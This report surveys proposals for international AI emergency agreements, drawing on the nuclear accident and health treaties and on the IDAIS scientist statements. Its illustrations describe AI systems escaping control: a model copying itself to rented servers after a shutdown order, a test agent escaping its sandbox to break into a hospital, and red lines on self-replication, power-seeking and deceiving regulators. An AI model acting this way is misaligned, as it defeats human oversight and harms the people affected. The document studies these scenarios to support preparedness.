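# Proposals for international AI emergency agreements, and the official arrangements that exist

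## What an AI emergency agreement would have to settle

In an AI emergency agreement, governments agree in advance how they will warn one another and respond if an AI system causes or threatens serious harm beyond one country. States have had conventions of this kind for nuclear accidents since 1986, and they have comparable rules for disease outbreaks. Their arrangements for AI are only partial. Scientists from China and the West have been asking for more since 2024, when a group meeting in Venice called for an international body, incident reporting and contingency plans. Gardels prints their recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

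The main argument for settling these matters early is that it would save time later. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down gases known as HFCs. A full American-led draft existed years before its adoption was politically possible, and states could then move fairly quickly. The comparison is imperfect because governments had years to discuss HFCs. Chatham House also concedes that adopting a ready draft would still depend on political will at the time.

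### Why one country may not be able to cope alone

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights. It can run wherever there are suitable computers, and people can use it from anywhere with an internet connection. A firm based in San Francisco could have a system that runs in a Swedish data centre, works for a customer in Brazil and disrupts a port in Kenya. No one country could then see the whole event. The United States could question the firm, Sweden could enter the data centre, Brazil could find out what the customer asked for, and Kenya would know what broke.

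In most countries, an AI system that causes an emergency will probably be foreign. A co-chair at a United Nations discussion said that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and those in China produced 35, compared with 13 from all other countries combined. AI computing capacity is also concentrated, with Europe holding 5% of the world total, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The government of Kenya or Portugal may therefore have to look after victims without having legal authority over the company or the computers.

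Competition makes it harder for countries to fix this separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an institution may favour stronger safeguards and still fear losing ground to others that move faster. It adds that coordination does not require identical rules everywhere, only attention to the gaps between them.

### Incident, emergency and loss of control

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether an AI system must cause harm or only come close to causing it. If a hospital's dosing software recommends ten times the right amount of a drug and a patient falls ill, that is an incident under any definition. If a nurse notices the error in time, it is an incident only under some. *Name it to tame it* presents the terms that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, proposed after more than 18 months of expert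 discussion. Under those terms, an "AI incident" requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, so the error the nurse caught would be an "AI hazard". Some other schemes count near misses as incidents. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that works on AI policy, listed inconsistent definitions first among the findings of its 2025 Athens Roundtable, a recurring conference on AI governance.

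In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Truby proposes reserving the word "emergency" for an extraordinary event that arises from the development, use or malfunction of AI, risks severe harm across borders and exceeds what any single country can handle. For example, an AI-driven attack might shut down card payments and ambulance dispatch in several countries on the same morning. Truby includes events in which officials only suspect that AI played a part, because proof may come late or never. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an earlier paper about the United States federal government, covers time-sensitive threats to national security, whether or not they cross a border. An international agreement needs a definition closer to Truby's.

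Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a company might order a system to shut down, then find that it has copied itself to rented servers and is still running. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) associate the term with autonomous, general-purpose AI and potentially catastrophic results. Gruetzemacher (2026) takes his definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report and looks at systems operating outside anyone's control.

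Loss of control and emergencies overlap but are not the same. Criminals who direct an AI system against the payment networks of six countries create an emergency, even though the system does exactly as they tell it. A runaway copy of an AI system that sits idle on a university server is a loss of control, but it has caused no harm yet and so is not even an incident in OECD terms. This difference matters when drafting an agreement, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

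### Reporting duties, hotlines, powers and plans

In public debate, people tend to conflate four different arrangements. A duty to report is a legal obligation to tell an authority that an incident has happened. A hotline is a standing channel through which governments can reach each other quickly. An authority with power to act is an office that can legally compel others, for instance to hand over records or take a service offline. A contingency plan sets out, before an emergency, who does what once a stated event happens.

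California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI incident reports. But as The Future Society puts it, "reporting is not response". The United States has no federal plan for responding when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, so a California official could receive a prompt and accurate report and have no instructions for acting on it.

The best-known hotline is the one that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and Chatham House recommends similar emergency back-channels for AI. Such a line does not oblige either government to send a message, and it gives neither of them any power over a company. A government can also have technical expertise without the legal powers to act on it. Britain has an AI Security Institute that tests advanced models, but TIME reported a London think tank's warning that the government lacks the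 emergency powers it would need, including powers to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to their models. Conversely, a government with sweeping emergency powers may learn of an incident from news reports because nobody had to report it.

Plans are the easiest of the four to produce, since a ministry can write one without new law, new staff or foreign contacts. But a plan written this way may have no capacity behind it, and it does little to coordinate others who haven't read it. The Athens Roundtable also found that "response capacity exists on paper only." Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, suggests that even companies underinvest in preparedness because whoever pays for it bears the full cost while everybody shares the benefit. He proposes that companies and authorities exchange their if-then logic in advance, including how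 they would get from a warning signal to a decision.

Other dangerous industries combine notification and containment while keeping them distinct. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes rapid notification and incident containment as two parts of one system, because security-critical sectors already have both. The same paper notes that many incidents need no immediate containment. A near miss should be reported and reviewed, but it would be a mistake for every report to trigger an intervention.

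### What unofficial talks can contribute

Many proposals for AI emergencies come from Track II dialogues, in which people who do not speak for their governments, such as scientists and former officials, discuss matters between states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that runs such dialogues, distinguishes them from Track 1, which is official diplomacy, and Track 1.5, in which officials and outsiders meet informally.

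A Track II statement is not binding. It cannot open a hotline, pay for a duty officer or require a company to report, and a professor who signs one commits at most himself. Governments find this convenient. R. David Edelman takes part in a long-running AI dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he describes the talks as a place to explore ideas rather than policies, where governments keep "total deniability" and may later adopt some of the results or none.

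The talks can prepare material for an agreement. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have worked on a glossary of AI terms, and according to Brookings they chose to compare how each side understands a word instead of settling for the weakest common definition. This work is slow, but without it two governments could discover during an emergency that they mean different things by "loss of control". Sensitive subjects limit the agenda. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that discussions could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how far a country's own capabilities have come. It lists international institutions, agreements and red lines (behaviours or uses of AI that must never occur) among the topics that carry little of either risk. Emergency procedures should be even safer to discuss, because a list of who telephones whom reveals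 nothing about how a model works.

History gives some support for taking such meetings seriously. According to the NTI, the Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of unofficial talks, and Gardels credits the Pugwash conferences of Cold War scientists with influencing several arms-control treaties. On AI, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, says that unofficial dialogues have already informed official negotiations. Such influence is hard to prove, because governments seldom credit the source of an idea they borrow, and most of those who vouch for Track II also organise or host it.

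### Six questions and a hospital

Whatever its form, an arrangement for AI emergencies has to answer six questions:

1. What triggers action?
2. Who tells whom?
3. How fast?
4. Who may order what?
5. What crosses borders?
6. Is the arrangement funded, rehearsed or enforced?

An invented case shows why each of these matters, though in 2026 AI agents under test did break into the systems of real organisations. A company in country A is testing an AI agent, a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The task is a hacking exercise on a sealed network, but a fault in the seal lets the agent reach the internet, and it breaks into the network of a hospital in country B. At four in the morning the hospital's laboratory system and patient records stop responding. The company has not noticed. Neither government knows whose agent is responsible, and nobody in country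 B knows that an AI agent is involved.

Nothing else in an agreement takes effect until its trigger is met. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out a sequence of eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. The first is whether AI was a cause. Three kinds of event are then escalated before anyone has confirmed harm: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the escape or theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. Of ten incidents tested against the criteria, five were judged to need international coordination, two warranted an alert, and three were screened out. The hospital case would give opposite results in the two countries. In country A, an agent loose on the internet qualifies at once, but only the company can see it. In country B there is harm but no sign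 of AI, so the case may well fail the first criterion. Truby's rule that suspicion is enough would help, but criminals attack hospitals often, and country B cannot alert the world each time.

Suppose both sides do report. The hospital tells its national cybersecurity agency, the company tells a regulator in country A, and neither office has any reason to compare its report with the other's. A hotline between the capitals does not help if country B doesn't know which capital to call. This is the strongest practical argument for some kind of common desk, such as the co-ordinator within the United Nations system that Truby wants, with a round-the-clock contact point in every country. The desk could match a missing agent with an unexplained break-in, provided somebody reports the missing agent. Some information will also come from outside the reporting chain. Gomez and Machado note in *When should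 an AI incident trigger an international response?* that certain state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence services and journalists detected them.

Existing reporting deadlines vary widely. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours of discovering an incident, depending on its severity. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Two days is a long time for a hospital without laboratory results, and Truby wants countries and companies to be able to exchange essential information in minutes. When the clock starts matters as much as how long it runs. If it starts when somebody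 confirms that AI was involved, it may never start in country B.

Then somebody has to stop the agent. The company can do so if it knows what is happening and its controls still work. Country A's government can order it to, if the law provides for that. Country B's government has no authority over the company. It can only order the hospital to disconnect its network, which hurts the patients further. Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions fixed in advance. These would include powers to demand data and temporarily restrict operations, and courts could check their use. Separate national powers may achieve little even when everyone agrees that something is wrong. People used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexual images of others without consent, including images of children. The law was clear in every country, but Just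 Security, an online law journal, judged that the global response still failed.

To end the episode, A and B have to share at least a warning, then the network addresses and logs that would let the hospital recognise the intruder, and perhaps engineers. Country A may hesitate to send the logs because they also show what its most advanced systems can do, and because sending them looks like a confession. The European code addresses the second concern by treating a report as no admission of wrongdoing, a principle that states could copy. Expert teams are harder to arrange, especially if A and B are rivals. Chatham House thinks cross-border rapid-response teams are most feasible among allies who already share intelligence.

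A signed agreement can contain all of this and still fail in an emergency. The duty officer's post may be vacant, the telephone number may be out of date, or the company may wait for its lawyers because it has nothing to lose by delaying. Rehearsals at least leave evidence that outsiders can check. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries, checks whether they belong to an international network of computer emergency teams and whether they have taken part since 2024 in multinational exercises with AI scenarios. A country that has done neither would have to improvise, though doing both doesn't prove that its government would cope.

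The cases below begin with nuclear accidents and epidemics, where states have used their rules in real emergencies. Proposals by scientists and researchers come next, followed by the reporting laws of the European Union and the United States, China's emergency planning, and the international bodies that collect reports or link safety institutes. The break-ins of 2026 show what happened when agents got out, and the scientists' letter of October 2026 and the US-China incident channel are the most recent attempts to do better. Each case answers at least one of the six questions, but most leave several open.

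## The rules states already have for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Experience with the rules for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks shows that an agreement must be specific to help anyone, and that a government can follow the rules and still leave others uninformed.

### Chernobyl and the two treaties of 1986

A reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government warned none of its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a nuclear plant in Sweden more than 1,000 kilometres away. Soviet state media first reported the accident that evening, in a few sentences. Other European governments had lost nearly three days in which they could have measured the fallout and warned people about milk and fresh vegetables.

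The treaties were drafted and adopted within five months of the explosion. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy, called for drafts. Experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and agreed on two texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's member states adopted both on 26 September. The notification treaty entered into force on 27 October, thirty days after three states had agreed to be bound by it, according to the agency's circular on the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect on 26 February 1987.

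The drafters could draw on earlier work. The preamble to the assistance treaty mentions guidelines on mutual emergency help that the IAEA had already been developing, which fits Chatham House's point that prior drafting saves time. The drafters left the hardest subject, nuclear weapons, out of the duty to notify. Iran wanted that duty to cover weapons and weapons tests, but the United States refused, on grounds of national security and because it did not consider weapons accidents a large enough hazard to the public. The compromise was an article under which states "may" report accidents outside the treaty's scope. American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts indicated that their governments would do so for weapons accidents, and Sweden's expert accepted the arrangement with great reluctance.

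### What a state has to report

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to give notice when an accident at a reactor or another listed civilian or military facility releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could affect another state's safety. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt and the radiation has not reached the border.

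The state where the accident happens decides for itself whether the release could affect other countries. Italy's expert objected to this during the drafting. He argued that the duty to notify should hold until it was clear that other countries would not be affected, and he declined to join the consensus on the treaty's scope. Sweden's expert expected neighbouring countries to agree "well-defined trigger levels" among themselves later. The weakness Italy identified is real, because a government that prefers silence can decide that the release is too small to matter abroad.

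Once the duty applies, the state must tell the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith" what happened, when and where. The treaty sets no limit in hours. The state must then promptly send the details it has, including:

- the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop;
- the quantity, composition and effective height of the release;
- current and forecast weather;
- radiation measurements and the protective steps taken or planned.

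A neighbouring state needs the height of the release and the wind forecast to estimate where the plume will go and decide which farms to test. The reporting state need only send the information available and update it later, so it does not have to wait until it is certain. It may also mark information as confidential.

Every state must name a contact point that can receive a message at any hour. The IAEA keeps the list of contact points, has its own, and passes each notification on to other governments. The IAEA cannot order a country to report or to shut down a reactor.

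Under the assistance treaty, a country may ask for help even if the accident happened elsewhere, and must say what it needs. According to the IAEA's summary, each government it asks decides whether it can help and on what terms. The requesting state directs the helpers on its own territory. States are supposed to tell the IAEA beforehand which experts and equipment they could lend.

*IAEA Incident and Emergency System and IAEA's response to accident* (Buglova, 2013) describes the treaties as one layer of a framework that also includes safety standards and working protocols. Buglova headed the IAEA's emergency centre. The agency rehearses these arrangements in a series of exercises called ConvEx. The simplest check whether contact points answer, and the largest, held every few years, simulate a severe accident with dozens of countries taking part.

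### How the system performed at Fukushima

The earthquake that led to the Fukushima disaster struck Japan on 11 March 2011 at 05:46 UTC. The IAEA (2011) gave its board a timeline of what followed. The agency activated its emergency system at 06:42, after a warning from its seismic safety centre. Staff reached Japan's official contact point at 07:21 and published the first message to other governments on a restricted website at 08:06, two hours and twenty minutes after the earthquake. By 09:39 they had asked weather centres to model where a release might travel. The agency's emergency centre then ran around the clock, and more than 200 people from across the agency volunteered for shifts.

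The legal duties played a smaller part in this. The agency contacted Japan, which supplied its information under the voluntary article that the drafters had added for other accidents. Japan never invoked the assistance treaty, although 22 countries and the European Commission offered help. Within a week the agency's director general was in Tokyo, where he asked for prompt official information and posted liaison officers to improve communication with the Japanese regulator. The first measurements from another government arrived through official channels only on 22 March, though 37 countries eventually sent some.

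This is the agency's account of its own work, so it may well be generous. Still, the episode suggests that a staffed office with current telephone numbers can be useful even when the state concerned doesn't formally use the treaty. The IAEA operates its emergency framework whether or not anyone invokes the conventions.

### How the health rules work

The International Health Regulations are the rules under which states report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. States rewrote them in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, and the regulations cover 196 countries, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025).

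The International Health Regulations are more precise than the nuclear treaty about what triggers a report. The *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, a flow chart annexed to the regulations, lists four diseases that a state must report even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, including those of unknown cause, officials ask whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO.

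An office in each country, the national focal point, sends the notification within 24 hours of the assessment. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the office seeks sign-off from the health ministry before reporting a confirmed case of a listed disease. If a case is strongly suspected but not yet confirmed by a laboratory, the office may talk to WHO anyway.

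The 24 hours start only when the assessment is complete, so a slow assessment delays notification. In proposals compiled by WHO (2023), the United States, India and New Zealand proposed requiring countries to finish it within 48 hours of the focal point receiving the information, and Russia and Malaysia wanted a similar limit. The amended article, as reproduced by the Council of the European Union, has no such limit and still counts 24 hours from the assessment. An annex does expect countries to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but only as one of the capacities they should build.

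WHO can follow up reports from other sources without waiting for a government to notify it. It can ask the country concerned to verify them, and that country must give a first reply within 24 hours. WHO's director-general can also declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts, even if the affected state disagrees. The declaration comes with non-binding recommendations.

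### Covid-19 and the amendments

On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a public statement by Wuhan's health authority about cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. They asked China for verification the next day, and China's first reply came late, on 3 January. A team in Shanghai published the virus's genome on 11 January, though other Chinese laboratories had sequenced it earlier. Publication allowed laboratories elsewhere to develop tests within days. WHO's expert committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January. The director-general declared an emergency on 30 January, by which time 18 countries outside China had confirmed cases.

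Better notification would have fixed only part of this, because no one could compel governments to follow WHO's advice. Many did little to prepare in February, after WHO had issued its highest alert, and others closed their borders against its advice.

The reforms took much longer than those after Chernobyl. Governments negotiated from 14 November 2022 to 24 May 2024 and adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, according to the European Commission. They took effect on 19 September 2025. Each country must now designate an authority to carry out the regulations, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. WHO can also declare a "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert. The conditions include international spread and a threat to the capacity of health systems, according to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025).

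The United States started the process of amending the International Health Regulations and then formally rejected the amendments, as Burci (2026) recounts in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, considers the rejection misguided. Amendments to the regulations bind every member that does not object by a deadline, whereas a treaty binds only those that ratify it. The amendment method brings in governments that would never get round to signing, but it cannot stop a determined government from leaving. Funding is also a problem for WHO, which Think Global Health describes as "being hollowed out in real time".

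| Question | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | An actual or likely release that may affect another state's safety | One of four listed diseases, or two yes answers to four questions |
| Who tells whom? | The accident state tells the IAEA and the states at risk | The national focal point tells WHO, which may also ask first |
| How fast? | "Forthwith", with no limit in hours | Within 24 hours of the assessment |
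| Who may order what? | The IAEA cannot give orders; a state that asks for help directs it on its own territory | WHO may declare an emergency, but its recommendations are not binding |
| What crosses borders? | Data on the release; experts and equipment on request | Data on cases and the disease; WHO support if the state accepts it |
| Funded, rehearsed, enforced? | Staffed centre and regular exercises; disputes may go to court, but states can opt out of this | Permanent WHO staff, but shrinking funds; no penalties |

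### Who wants to copy these systems for AI

Truby names both the health regulations and the nuclear accident treaties as models for his proposed United Nations co-ordinator and national contact points. He does not want a new agency with wide powers. In a separate essay, which the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises, he adds shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, compares the case for AI agreements with the management of nuclear risks, in remarks quoted in Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026).

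Gomez and colleagues modelled their list of events that need immediate escalation, such as the theft of a model's weights, on the four diseases that states must always report. A health ministry reports a single case of smallpox without waiting for deaths, because by the time many people are dying it is too late to contain the disease. The reasoning carries over well to a company that loses control of a model's weights, since it may never see what the thieves do with them.

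The health rules also offer a precedent for Truby's view that suspicion should be enough, since a doctor can report an unusual pneumonia before anyone knows which virus is causing it.

### Where the analogy fails

Other countries can detect radiation from a nuclear accident. Sweden found out about Chernobyl without Soviet help, and after Fukushima a global network built to detect nuclear tests supplied readings from its own stations. Viruses are harder to trace, but when they spread abroad, foreign laboratories can sequence them. A government that conceals a reactor accident or an epidemic will probably be found out, which gives it some reason to report early.

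There is no such assurance with AI incidents. Truby expects the first signs of many AI emergencies to look like an ordinary outage or security failure. The evidence needed to explain them, such as a record of an agent's actions, may exist only on the computers of the company that built the agent or the customer that ran it. Gomez and colleagues conclude that a trigger fails if it depends on data that nobody holds. It also fails in practice if only a company holds the data and has no duty to share it.

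Private ownership is only part of the explanation. A private company ran the Fukushima plant, and the notification treaty expressly covers accidents involving companies under a state's jurisdiction. The treaty can work because nuclear operators need a licence and answer to a regulator that can enter the site. Governments can only pass on information they have, so an AI version of the treaty would depend on national laws that require companies to report to them. Only some places have such laws.

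An AI agreement would also need its own list of data, because some nuclear data, such as the height of a radioactive plume, has no counterpart in an AI incident. Besides network addresses and logs, the list would probably cover which model was involved, whether it was still running and which stolen passwords it was using. The nuclear treaty's provision for confidential data would matter more for AI incidents.

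These rules may also be too slow for AI. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* argues that an AI failure could spread across connected networks in minutes, whereas an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days. If so, even acting as fast as the IAEA did on 11 March 2011 would not stop the damage, and a 24-hour deadline that starts after an assessment would mainly help warn countries the incident had not yet reached. Automatic alerts between technical teams might help, but neither older system offers a model for them.

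Some AI harms have no clear start date. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues point out that a rule written for separate events would either miss such a harm or be triggered by it permanently. They suggest watching for abnormal changes in its rate or severity, as banks do with fraud losses. Health officials have faced a similar problem with polio, which WHO declared an international emergency in 2014 and kept as one for more than a decade.

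Metzl, in *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, objects to using nuclear and health institutions as models for AI. When OpenAI's Sam Altman and others called in 2023 for AI regulators based on the nuclear ones, Metzl replied that the nuclear efforts, though far better than nothing, had "significantly failed", and that WHO also had weaknesses. He was criticizing the control of atomic energy and weapons as a whole, so his point applies less to a narrow system for reporting accidents. But the notification treaty shares one of the wider system's limits, because the nuclear powers kept their weapons outside its binding duties. States that use advanced AI for military or intelligence work would very likely ask for the same exemption.

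Existing organisations could still prepare some emergency procedures if governments can't agree on a treaty. Chatham House suggests that the United Nations Office on Digital and Emerging Technologies write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders, and that the Financial Stability Board, which co-ordinates financial regulators, extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. The IAEA's response to Fukushima lends this some support, since the agency was working from a response plan and an operations manual written years earlier. But the IAEA's member governments had already named their contact points, and the UN office would first have to persuade governments to name theirs.

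## The 2024 Venice statement and the scientist dialogues behind it

About thirty people signed the statement that came out of a meeting of scientists in Venice in September 2024. It lists most of the parts an AI emergency agreement would need but defines hardly any of them. Unlike the governments that drafted the nuclear accident treaties, the scientists were not responding to a disaster and did not have the IAEA to host them. The group discussed other subjects at its later meetings.

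### Who meets and who signs

The Venice meeting was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track II series that began in 2023. Its conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI labs. In 2024 the Forum was a project of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, co-hosted the meeting.

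Some of the Venice signatories held public posts. Ong Chen Hui was assistant chief executive of the Singapore government agency that regulates media and develops the digital economy. Kwok-Yan Lam ran Singapore's AI safety institute. Zeng Yi, of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Others had left office, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Two came from companies that build advanced models: Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI in Beijing, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American developer Anthropic. Six worked for the Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI or the Berggruen Institute.

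No serving American official signed. Singaporean officials attended, so the meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than its label suggests. Ong's signature did not commit Singapore to anything, but it meant that someone who might one day help run a national contact point had read the text and agreed with it.

### Oxford and Beijing

The dialogues began on 31 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit. Most of the statement from that first meeting concerned prevention. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a press release from Russell's research centre, CHAI, Bengio called on developers to show that their approach was safe before they trained or deployed a system.

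The Oxford text, IDAIS (2023), also recommended red lines that, if crossed, would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all its copies. It called for governments to cooperate to preserve the ability to do this, but did not specify the red lines or who would order a termination. It also called for governments to track AI incidents, without explaining how they would learn of them.

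A company that runs a model only on its own servers can probably find and stop every copy. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model at home, and nobody has a full list of who did. The Oxford signatories seem to have seen this problem, because they wanted compulsory registration to cover open-source copies and derivatives above a certain capability. But registration would help an authority find the law-abiding users, who are the least likely to be a danger.

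The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), those present included the founding and current chairmen of BAAI, a Beijing research institute. The chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI, another Chinese company, signed, as did the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The group now supplied the red lines that it had left out in Oxford. The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) wanted to rule out any AI system that:

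- can replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed to this and helped with it;
- acts to gain undue power or influence;
- makes it substantially easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breaches the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
- can carry out cyberattacks by itself that do serious financial or comparable damage;
- can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

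Three of these red lines concern what a system can do. If a developer found in a laboratory test that its model could copy itself, the model would have crossed a red line without causing any harm. That makes it a useful warning sign, because there would still be time to act. The red line on power-seeking depends on what a system does, so someone has to notice its actions and then decide whether the increase in its influence was "undue". The wording would give little help to officials who had to decide this in an emergency.

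The Beijing text was much more specific than the Oxford one about what counts as dangerous, but less specific about what should happen next. It left out the duty to shut down every copy, incident tracking and any plan for an emergency. Its measures were meant to stop a dangerous system from existing or spreading. Countries would register models and training runs above set thresholds, developers would have to show that their systems won't cross the red lines, and an international audit would check each country's rules. A country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. On the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials who, according to the organisers, responded enthusiastically.

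### What the Venice text asks for

The organisers wanted the Venice meeting to work out how to enforce the Beijing red lines. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI wrote that participants had worked to create "concrete proposals". The result was IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the statement as "enacted", meaning only that the group issued it, and no government has adopted it as law.

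The signatories begin by calling for each state to develop authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its jurisdiction. An office could detect an incident by receiving reports from companies, inspecting data centres or watching for unusual attacks on networks, but the statement doesn't specify which. To respond, the office would need either legal powers or people with the skills to help, and the statement doesn't list any powers.

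The national authorities would then coordinate on a global contingency plan for "severe AI incidents and catastrophic risks". They could start writing it as soon as two countries had such authorities, without waiting for a new organisation. In the longer term, the signatories want an international regime that prevents anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks. This is a much bigger demand, and a government could reject it but still accept the contingency plan.

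The emergency proposals themselves appear under the title "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions". In the summary at the start, national authorities meet, work together and commit to five things:

- **Model registration**, in which a developer enters its model on an official list.
- **Disclosures**, in which it tells the authority about the model.
- **Incident reporting**.
- **Tripwires**, measurable signs fixed in advance that oblige somebody to act.
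- **Contingency plans**.

The later, more detailed section treats the five differently. It proposes an international body that would bring the national authorities together, help them develop and audit their rules, and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, "including model registration, disclosure, and tripwires". Incident reporting and contingency plans come three sentences later, as something that "experts and safety authorities should establish", and the international body has no stated duty to check that they do.

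The drafters may not have meant much by this, since the word "including" leaves the list open and the summary gives all five measures equal weight. But a government that wanted to do as little as possible could quote the detailed version to argue that incident reports and contingency plans were optional. Other countries would need those two measures most once something had gone wrong. The three in the minimum set mostly work beforehand, which makes sense in a text meant to prevent breaches of the Beijing red lines.

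Registration would still be somewhat useful in an emergency, because it would give an authority a list of companies to call. A tripwire could be more useful, but only if it came with instructions for what to do when it is triggered. The statement comes closest to defining a tripwire in another part, which describes "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model that reaches one would face more rigorous testing, and a state could require independent experts to approve the developer's case for its safety before further training or deployment. These are sensible responses to a warning, but they deal with a model that the developer still controls.

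The sanction is also only loosely connected to emergencies. The signatories suggest that the international body could, over time, help to enforce safety rules through incentives and penalties "such as conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards". These are the rules of the Safety Assurance Framework, under which developers have to show that powerful models are safe before deploying them. The statement proposes no penalty for concealing an incident. Its wording is also softer than that of the Beijing statement six months earlier, which said that access to markets "should be conditioned" on an international audit. The Venice statement mentions conditional market access only as an example of what the body could do.

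Excluding a country's AI products from a market as a penalty takes months of legal work and punishes firms that had nothing to do with the incident. It might persuade a medium-sized country to adopt reporting rules, but the United States and China, which produce most of the models that could cause a severe incident, are both large enough to retaliate.

The rest of the statement covers safety cases, independent audits, and research into ways of verifying what developers and states claim, including declarations of large training runs. Two of the proposals there would also matter in an emergency: a centralised database for tracking AI incidents, suggested as part of monitoring after deployment, and automated checks that would safely shut down a model operated in an environment it was not designed for.

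The version in Gardels differs from the IDAIS copy in a few places. It sets a funding target of a third of AI research and development instead of "a significant fraction", and it describes the auditing of national rules as "eventual". Both versions list the same minimum measures.

### The six questions

| Question | What the Venice text provides | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | "Severe" incidents, catastrophic risks, tripwires | What an incident is, what makes it severe, what the tripwires are |
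| Who tells whom? | National authorities coordinate; incident reporting should exist | Who must report, to which office, and through which contact points |
| How fast? | Nothing | Every deadline |
| Who may order what? | Experts may have to approve a safety case; software may shut a model down | Who can order a shutdown during an incident |
| What crosses borders? | Dialogue between authorities, mutual recognition of safety rules, possibly declarations of training runs | Incident data, warnings, expert help |
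| Funded, rehearsed, enforced? | A call to resource AI safety institutes, research funds, possible loss of market access | The international body's host, members and budget; any exercises |

In the hospital case, the agent escapes from a company's test in country A and breaks into a hospital in country B. If both countries had done what the Venice signatories asked, country A's authority would have the company's model on its register and might know something about its capabilities. It would learn of the escape only if the company reported it, under a rule and deadline set by A's own experts. Country B's authority could respond within its own borders, but it would have no designated number to call in country A and no agreed form for the logs it needed.

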